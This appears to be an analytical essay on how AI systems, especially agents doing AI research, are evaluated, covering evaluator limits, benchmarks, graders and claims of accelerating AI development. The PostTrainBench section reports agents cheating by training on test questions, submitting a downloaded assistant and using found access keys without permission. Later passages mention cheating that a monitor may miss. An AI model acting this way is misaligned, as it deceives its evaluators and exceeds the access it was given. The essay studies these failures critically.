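Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it discovered the problems in its own audit.

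Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He worries about possibly serious errors in the proofs without a Lean version. Even correct proofs can be hard to use. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the manuscripts, he would probably have deleted them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other mathematicians better.

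OpenAI's previous release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was much smaller. In it, the company said that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs, and that it took responsibility for their correctness. Few companies could do that for 722 manuscripts at once. The model can now produce arguments faster than people can read them.

The correct results show the minimum of the model's mathematical ability, which may be greater than its failures suggest. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones the model failed to solve, which would show how often it succeeds.

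### What an evaluator can tell apart

A judge can usually recognise a correct mathematical proof if its steps are small enough. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks what a judge can establish when it cannot see the difference between two cases. He starts from *discrimination*, the set of differences between inputs that an agent can detect. Inputs that the agent cannot tell apart belong to the same group, so its discrimination divides all inputs into non-overlapping groups, a division mathematicians call a partition.

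Take four payroll programs as the inputs:

- Program 1 calculates wages correctly and keeps bank details private.
- Program 2 calculates wages correctly but leaks bank details.
- Program 3 gets wages wrong but keeps bank details private.
- Program 4 gets wages wrong and leaks bank details.

The evaluator checks only the wages, so it separates {1, 2} from {3, 4}. It then gives each examinee an *echo test*. It sends the examinee a program, and the examinee passes if it sends back one that the evaluator cannot tell from the original. Three examinees with different discrimination might reply like this:

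| Examinee | Groups it can tell apart | Replies to 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1, 1, 3, 3 | Passes |
| B | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Passes |
| C | {1}, {2, 3}, {4} | 1, 2, 2, 4 | Fails on 3 |

The proof that a pass gives a floor but no ceiling has four steps:

1. An examinee's reply depends only on what it can detect, so it gives the same reply to inputs that it cannot tell apart.
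2. C cannot tell 2 from 3, so it gives one reply to both. The evaluator accepts only 1 or 2 as a reply to program 2, and only 3 or 4 as a reply to program 3. C has to fail on one of them.
3. The same happens to any examinee that confuses two inputs that the evaluator separates. An examinee that passes on every input can therefore detect at least every difference that the evaluator can. This is the floor.
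4. B can tell 1 from 2, but the evaluator cannot, so B's replies look exactly like A's. The evaluator cannot find out whether an examinee that passes detects more than it does, so there is no ceiling.

A system may also show less than it can do. For both reasons, good or bad behaviour on a test cannot by itself prove that a system lacks an ability. C's failure is also easy to misread, because C is worse than the evaluator at telling 2 from 3 but can tell 1 from 2, which the evaluator cannot.

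Mahran calls a test *gradable* by an evaluator if any two inputs that the evaluator cannot tell apart have the same acceptable replies. A test that asks which programs leak bank details is not gradable by the wage checker, because it cannot tell programs 1 and 2 apart and they need different answers. He proves that no gradable test can establish more about an examinee's discrimination than the echo test does. An evaluator therefore cannot establish more by asking harder questions unless it can also detect more differences between inputs.

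A second evaluator that checks only for leaks separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}, and the two evaluators together can tell all four programs apart. But a second evaluator that checked only the wages, like the first, would add nothing, however many times it repeated the check.

### Detecting a difference and doing the job

The floor in Mahran's theorem concerns discrimination, which is necessary but not sufficient for competence. A designer that cannot tell program 2 from program 3 will be wrong about the wages in at least one of them. But any system that can copy its input will pass the echo test, even if it cannot write a payroll program. To test competence, Mahran suggests asking for a paraphrase instead of a copy.

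Because of this gap, a judge can also certify some abilities beyond its own, which is consistent with the theorem. A judge that cannot factor a 600-digit number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. It can therefore establish that a designer's program is good at factoring without being able to find the factors itself.

The colour-blind verifier seems to do even better, establishing that the prover can detect a difference the verifier cannot. This works because the verifier knows which ball is in which hand. If that knowledge counts as something the evaluator detects, the evaluator separates the two cases and the theorem still holds. An evaluator who is poor at finding faults in software can use the same method. A colleague inserts faults into some programs, the evaluator keeps a list of which ones, and the designer has to say which programs are faulty.

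Mahran's other assumptions are less realistic. The evaluator has to try every input, which is impossible for programs, and he does not work out how many inputs would be enough. The examinee must carry nothing over from one question to the next, although many AI systems have memory. His partitions are exact, whereas a real system might notice a leak seven times out of ten. An examinee that answers at random could pass incorrectly, but this is unlikely. If it cannot tell 2 from 3, it would get both right at most one time in four. If the evaluator repeated the pair five times, the chance would fall to about one in a thousand.

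The theorem also does not cover *debate*, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. If one system points to the line of code that leaks bank details, a judge who would have missed it may see the problem. This depends on that system finding the leak and explaining it well.

### Who evaluates the evaluator

A pass means little unless people know which differences the evaluator can detect. The evaluator cannot find this out alone, because when it looks at programs 1 and 2 separately, it sees nothing to suggest that they differ. A second evaluator could reveal this blind spot, but it would have its own, and revealing those would require a third. Mahran concludes that no evaluator has a privileged place at the end of this series.

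The judge in the Generalized Turing Test has the same limitation, since it can reject an imitator only for differences it notices. Alexander's designers face a related one when they try to verify that their products are always right. People can still improve an evaluator despite the regress, just as they improved thermometers without first having a perfect one. If customers of the payroll company discover that their bank details have leaked, people can add a check for leaks to the evaluator, even though nobody can guarantee that no other faults remain.

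### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. The model's horizon might therefore be 20 hours or 200 hours.

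Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If a model solved three of five long tasks, with one attempt at each, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but said they were not robust either.

Harder tasks would help, but few people can write them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a test question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. If every leading model answers the same 95 of 100 questions correctly, only the other five can separate them. Writing more questions at that level takes deep knowledge of a field, an understanding of how AI models fail and a way to establish the right answer. Many less expert writers cannot replace one person who has all three.

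The evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and testing. They earned on average 15 to 25 percent more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This is consistent with a shortage but does not measure one directly. The data cover training work as well as testing, and they come from a company that profits from demand for experts.

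The shortage also matters less where answers are easy to check. A computer can generate as many large numbers to factor as an evaluator wants. Mathematicians posed many open problems before any AI model could solve them, and Lean can check a proposed solution once someone has correctly translated the problem into Lean's language. Experts are hardest to replace in fields such as medicine and law, where specialists may disagree about the right answer.

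### AI systems as graders

AI systems can grade far more work than people can, but they have their own limits. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI graders with investment bankers. AI agents had completed 24 tasks typical of junior bankers, producing files such as spreadsheets and presentations. Two bankers separately checked the work against 2,464 yes-or-no requirements. They agreed on 92.1 percent of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest.

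The researchers scored each AI grader by how well it identified unmet requirements. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unmet requirements that the grader catches with the share of its complaints that are justified. A grader that approved everything would score 0, even though it would be right about the 66.3 percent of requirements that the agents had met. The researchers' own grader, Gandalf, scored 0.864 with the model Gemini 3 Flash, and the best existing grader scored 0.852. If Gandalf's two shares were equal, it would have missed about one unmet requirement in seven.

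Some grading errors may come from limits on what the grader can inspect. Gandalf opens the original files. Of two existing graders, Archipelago reads text extracted from the files, and AutoRubric reads only a record of what the agent did. A grader that cannot see a spreadsheet's formulas cannot tell a calculated total from one the agent typed in. But access to the files does not explain all the differences between graders. Archipelago came close to Gandalf on the banking tasks and fell behind on a set of personal-productivity tasks, while AutoRubric did the reverse.

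A grader can also lack the skill to judge other systems, even when it is good at writing software. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding assistants to write software that evaluates other AI agents. The assistants often planned a sensible assessment of quality but then wrote code that only counted keywords. The share of evaluations that gave meaningful results on the first run rose from 17.5 to 65 percent when the assistants had specialist instructions, templates and up-to-date documentation.

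The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.5 compare pairs of these evaluations, and checked its verdicts against those of three human experts. It chose the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of 40 cases, but the experts preferred one particular system in 79.5 percent of their comparisons, which made agreement easier. Opus matched the experts in only 60 percent of cases on whether the code followed the plan, and in 50 percent on the quality of the plan. So it had trouble recognising the kind of mismatch between plan and code that AI assistants had trouble avoiding. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of these two questions. The experts' close agreement with each other is some evidence against that, but 40 cases are too few to settle it.

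Mahran cites more direct evidence from Goel and colleagues, who found in 2025 that an AI judge gives a higher score to a system whose mistakes resemble its own. A judge that would have made the same mistake may not notice it. Asking one model for ten verdicts can reduce random errors, but it will not reveal a fault the model cannot detect. A weaker model that makes different mistakes might find it.

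## How AI systems that do AI research are evaluated

AI developers now use AI systems to write training code, prepare data and run experiments. These are the clearest present cases of systems that design other systems. Some published evaluations measure how much of the work the AI systems do. Others measure their scores on set tasks, expert judgments of their answers to open questions, or the estimated increase in the speed of AI development. An evaluator has to decide which of the four claims each result supports: that the product works (claim 1) or is intelligent (claim 2), or that the designer is intelligent (claim 3) or generally intelligent (claim 4).

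### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels:

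- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without a person.

Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

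Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures the share of work that AI leads, not how quickly the company makes progress. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and AI leads one. If the company adds 34 minor tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, and AI leads them all, AI's share rises to 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 percent, although people do exactly as much as before. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, so it could easily generate extra work of this kind.

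The ratings are also open to doubt because Claude models judged Claude's own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. People could check the index by rating a sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings. If the rating method stayed the same, a constant bias would probably distort the 26 percent figure more than the rise since February.

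The index indirectly supports claim 1, since staff would be unlikely to keep giving Claude work it did badly. It supports claim 3 much less, because a person still supervises the work at AL4 and may have made the hardest decision by choosing the task.

### Tasks with automatic scores

Set tasks avoid some of these problems because a computer can score the result, as it did for the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make the code that trains an AI model run faster. Successive Claude models increased the speed-up from about 3 times to about 52 times. An evaluator can check the result by timing the original and modified code and confirming that they train equally good models.

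If a piece of code takes up a tenth of a research project's time, making it run 52 times as fast speeds up the whole project by only about 11 percent, because the other nine-tenths takes as long as before. This is an example of Amdahl's law. The Decoder applies the same law to programming at Anthropic, where human review of code has become the bottleneck. The 52-fold figure also depends on the starting code, since slow code leaves more room for improvement.

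Another test, CORE-Bench, measures whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic calls reproducing results a prerequisite for original research, and acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

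*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests something closer to designing an AI system. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to make it a useful assistant, a stage called post-training. The agent receives a model that has been through only the first stage, one test to improve it on, and ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor. It has to find data, choose a training method, run the training and try again if the result is poor. In the original experiments, the best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent, while the official assistants that companies had made from the same kinds of model averaged 51.1 percent.

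Newer agents have narrowed the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November 2026, gives results for one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over seven tests. The last column shows how much of the distance from the base model to the official assistant each agent covered:

| Agent and harness | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no post-training | 4.5 | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 in Cursor | 19.9 | 38% |
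| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 27.5 | 57% |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | 30.3 | 64% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 30.8 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.5 | 79% |
| Official assistant | 44.8 | 100% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones, which covered more than one base model. They also combine tests with very different results. Sol's model scored 93.5 percent at calling software functions, compared with 84 for the official assistant, but 13.6 compared with 49.2 on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests.

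The official assistant is a demanding human baseline in one way and an easy one in another. Its makers did not have to finish in ten hours on one processor. But they had to produce a single model for every kind of request, while a PostTrainBench agent works towards a particular test. The figures do not show what a skilled person could do under the agent's limits. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, agents did beat a human baseline, according to a survey of earlier work by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

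Some agents cheated on PostTrainBench by training on the test questions, downloading a finished assistant instead of making one, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. An agent that submits a downloaded assistant can get a high score for something people designed.

Even when an agent doesn't cheat, its score depends on both the model and its harness. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving the agent more structure. One organises the agent's search for data, and another divides the job into explicit steps for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo generates many practice tasks so that developers can train models to do post-training. If developers use it widely, a high score on PostTrainBench will partly reflect practice, which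 Chollet's definition of intelligence is meant to discount.

PostTrainBench supports claim 1 and, for one kind of job, claim 3. It doesn't clearly support claim 2. The agent's products are language models that can answer questions, but much of what they know comes from earlier training that the agent had no part in.

### Automated researchers and 28 people

A PostTrainBench agent mostly has to apply known methods well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to propose methods for correcting ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattering the user. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 4.8, the model they tested. The team published its code and benchmarks, so others can repeat the work.

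For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeated these steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, search the web and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any result.
3. Train a small model for about 30 minutes, once a monitoring model has approved the code.
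4. Receive a score and post it where the other agents can read it.

The score measures how far the method moved the model towards a perfect result on three to five tests. If a model starts at 60 percent on a test and reaches 80, it has closed half the gap. The software combines the per-test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent cannot make up for no progress on one test by doing very well on another. The software also rejects methods that significantly damage the model's general abilities.

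Each fault also had a held-out test that the agents never saw. On all ten of these tests, the method with the best score on the visible tests beat the untrained model. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the model's safety score and preserved its general abilities.

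But the people had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not test or revise it, whereas the agents learned from every result. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would typically be about 5 points too high. The people had only about four ideas for each fault, so they gained less from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

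They also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents did not need a researcher to choose the starting point. However, the agents could abandon the human idea after a fair trial, and every run had the same kind of literature survey.

The survey seems to have mattered more. In single runs on flattery, removing it lowered the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, and preventing the agents from reading each other's results lowered that share from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Of the methods proposed for flattery, 98 percent used one general technique based on earlier published work. When another model rejected ideas that were not new enough, the agents could move further from the usual approaches. The resulting methods generalised better for one fault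 and worse for another. Much of the agents' success may therefore have come from choosing a good published technique and adjusting it many times.

The study supports claim 1 well, and it supports claim 3 for problems that someone already knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on harder questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to such research.

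### Open research questions

Some developers have tested AI systems on open questions, where the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, by submitting AI-written papers to conferences under blind review. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop. Acceptances can mislead when developers do not report how many papers they submitted. If each paper has a 20 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

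Kirgis and colleagues used what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the main question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote it grade the agent's answer. The agent cannot have seen the paper's findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

One evaluation used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a tabular model's input data differs from its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with additional GPUs, full web access and a $3,000 budget for model usage.

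The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, since nine of eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow.

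Both agents dropped their more ambitious ideas after small experiments and settled for a negative result. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both agents ended with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added qualifications instead of starting again. The agents' own reviewing software never accepted a draft. Because the experiment included no good paper to test it on, this doesn't show whether the software could recognise poor research or would have rejected everything.

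Kirgis and colleagues say some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the study's design and interpretation. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The original harness had a bug that repeatedly wiped the agents' working memory. To check whether the harness had caused the failure, the researchers repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. Sol found more realistic data but made most of the same mistakes, and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

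Chen's agents also used Opus 4.8, but they got a score after every half-hour of training, while Kirgis's agents had to judge their own progress. This could explain much of the difference, but the two studies also used different harnesses and tasks. The shadow evaluations support claim 1 for the software that the agents wrote, and give some evidence against claim 4. They do not establish a ceiling, because a system that could answer half of all such questions would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time.

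### Whether AI development is speeding up

In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. If OpenAI is right, its result supports claim 3 for well-defined tasks. The word "intern" suggests a broader ability, since employers expect human interns to learn unfamiliar kinds of work.

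An AI system that is useful as a research intern may not speed up a company's progress, and a company can also progress faster without one by hiring people or buying computers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to isolate AI's own effect by asking whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call such acceleration *self-sustaining acceleration*.

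Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation developers need to train a model to a given level. An improvement affects later research in two ways. It can make the next discovery easier or harder, and it produces more capable AI models that can help with research. The model measures each effect by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent:

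total effect = direct effect of efficiency on discovery + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery)

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery is greater than 1. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.5, and the effect of capability on discovery is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then raises the rate of discovery by only 0.8 percent, so discovery does not keep pace with efficiency, and percentage growth slows. If AI became more useful and the effect of capability on discovery rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

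To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that for acceleration to be self-sustaining, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent a point would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 for gains of 15 percent. AI could therefore more than double research productivity without making acceleration self-sustaining. They say the effect has been growing, so it might pass the threshold soon.

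The 9 percent is a rough estimate based on how much engineers reportedly gain from AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. If engineers overestimate the help they receive, the true figure is lower. METR also objected that the report did not account for the possibility that AI might substantially speed up R&D before it does all the work.

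On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on the company's internal evidence. AP (2026) reported the same day that an independent monitoring group, evidently METR, had found that Anthropic was developing AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its pace.

Few outsiders can check the new figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. It adds that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain. The doubling also does not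 show how much of the change came from AI, because a company can speed up by adding staff and computing power.

Even self-sustaining acceleration would not establish claim 4. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI systems might improve rapidly at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at a broad range of other work.

### Which claim each result supports

| Evidence | Who measured it | Claim it best supports | Main way it can mislead |
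|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic, using its own models | 1, indirectly | The share can rise without faster progress |
| Training-code speed-up | Anthropic | 1 | One faster step may barely shorten a project |
| PostTrainBench | Academic and independent researchers, by automatic score | 1, and 3 for one kind of job | Cheating, and help from the harness, can raise the score |
| Automated alignment researchers | Chen and colleagues, partly at Anthropic | 1, and 3 for measurable problems | Agents could revise their ideas and people could not |
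| Shadow evaluations | Kirgis and colleagues, with the papers' authors | 1, for engineering only | Two failures can look like a ceiling |
| "Research intern" | OpenAI | 3, for well-defined tasks | The name suggests more than the definition |
| Productivity estimate | Cunningham and colleagues | 1, for research as a whole | It relies on what engineers report |
| Pace of development at Anthropic | METR | 1, indirectly | More staff and computing power also raise the pace |

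None of these measurements directly tests claim 2, and none covers enough kinds of work to establish claim 4.

### A judgement that an evaluator could defend

An evaluator could reasonably conclude that Claude Opus 4.8, working in Chen's harness, can design training methods that reduce known faults in small language models. The argument has four steps:

1. The best methods beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests. If the methods had made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,024 times.
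2. Luck in choosing the best of 150 scores does not explain the result, because that choice used the visible tests and not the held-out ones.
3. Cheating is an unlikely explanation. The researchers found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of these became a reported method. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some cases, but the computer's operating system kept the held-out questions out of the agents' reach.
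4. The agents worked without human ideas in the main runs. People still chose the faults and tests and built the harness, so the conclusion covers Opus 4.8 and the harness together.

This sets a lower bound on the system's design ability. An evaluator could find out how much of that ability depends on Opus 4.8's judgement by giving the same number of attempts to a simpler program that picks published methods at random, adjusts them and keeps the best. If that program did equally well, most of the ability would come from the literature and the search.

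### A judgement that the data do not allow

The same evaluator could not conclude that Claude can design an AI model more capable than itself, as Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to showing this. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, brought the early Opus model to 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

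A weaker model therefore improved the behaviour of a stronger one. But Opus 4.8 was already more capable than Sonnet when the experiment began, so Sonnet did not create that advantage. Sonnet could only create training data, not propose new training methods. The 26 percent on Anthropic's index is not evidence that an AI system can produce a more capable one by itself either, because people supervised that work and did or shared the rest.

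Concluding that Claude cannot design a more capable model would also go beyond the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. A direct test would give Claude the data and computing power that its developers used for an earlier model, let it make all the design decisions, and compare the resulting model with Claude on held-out tasks.
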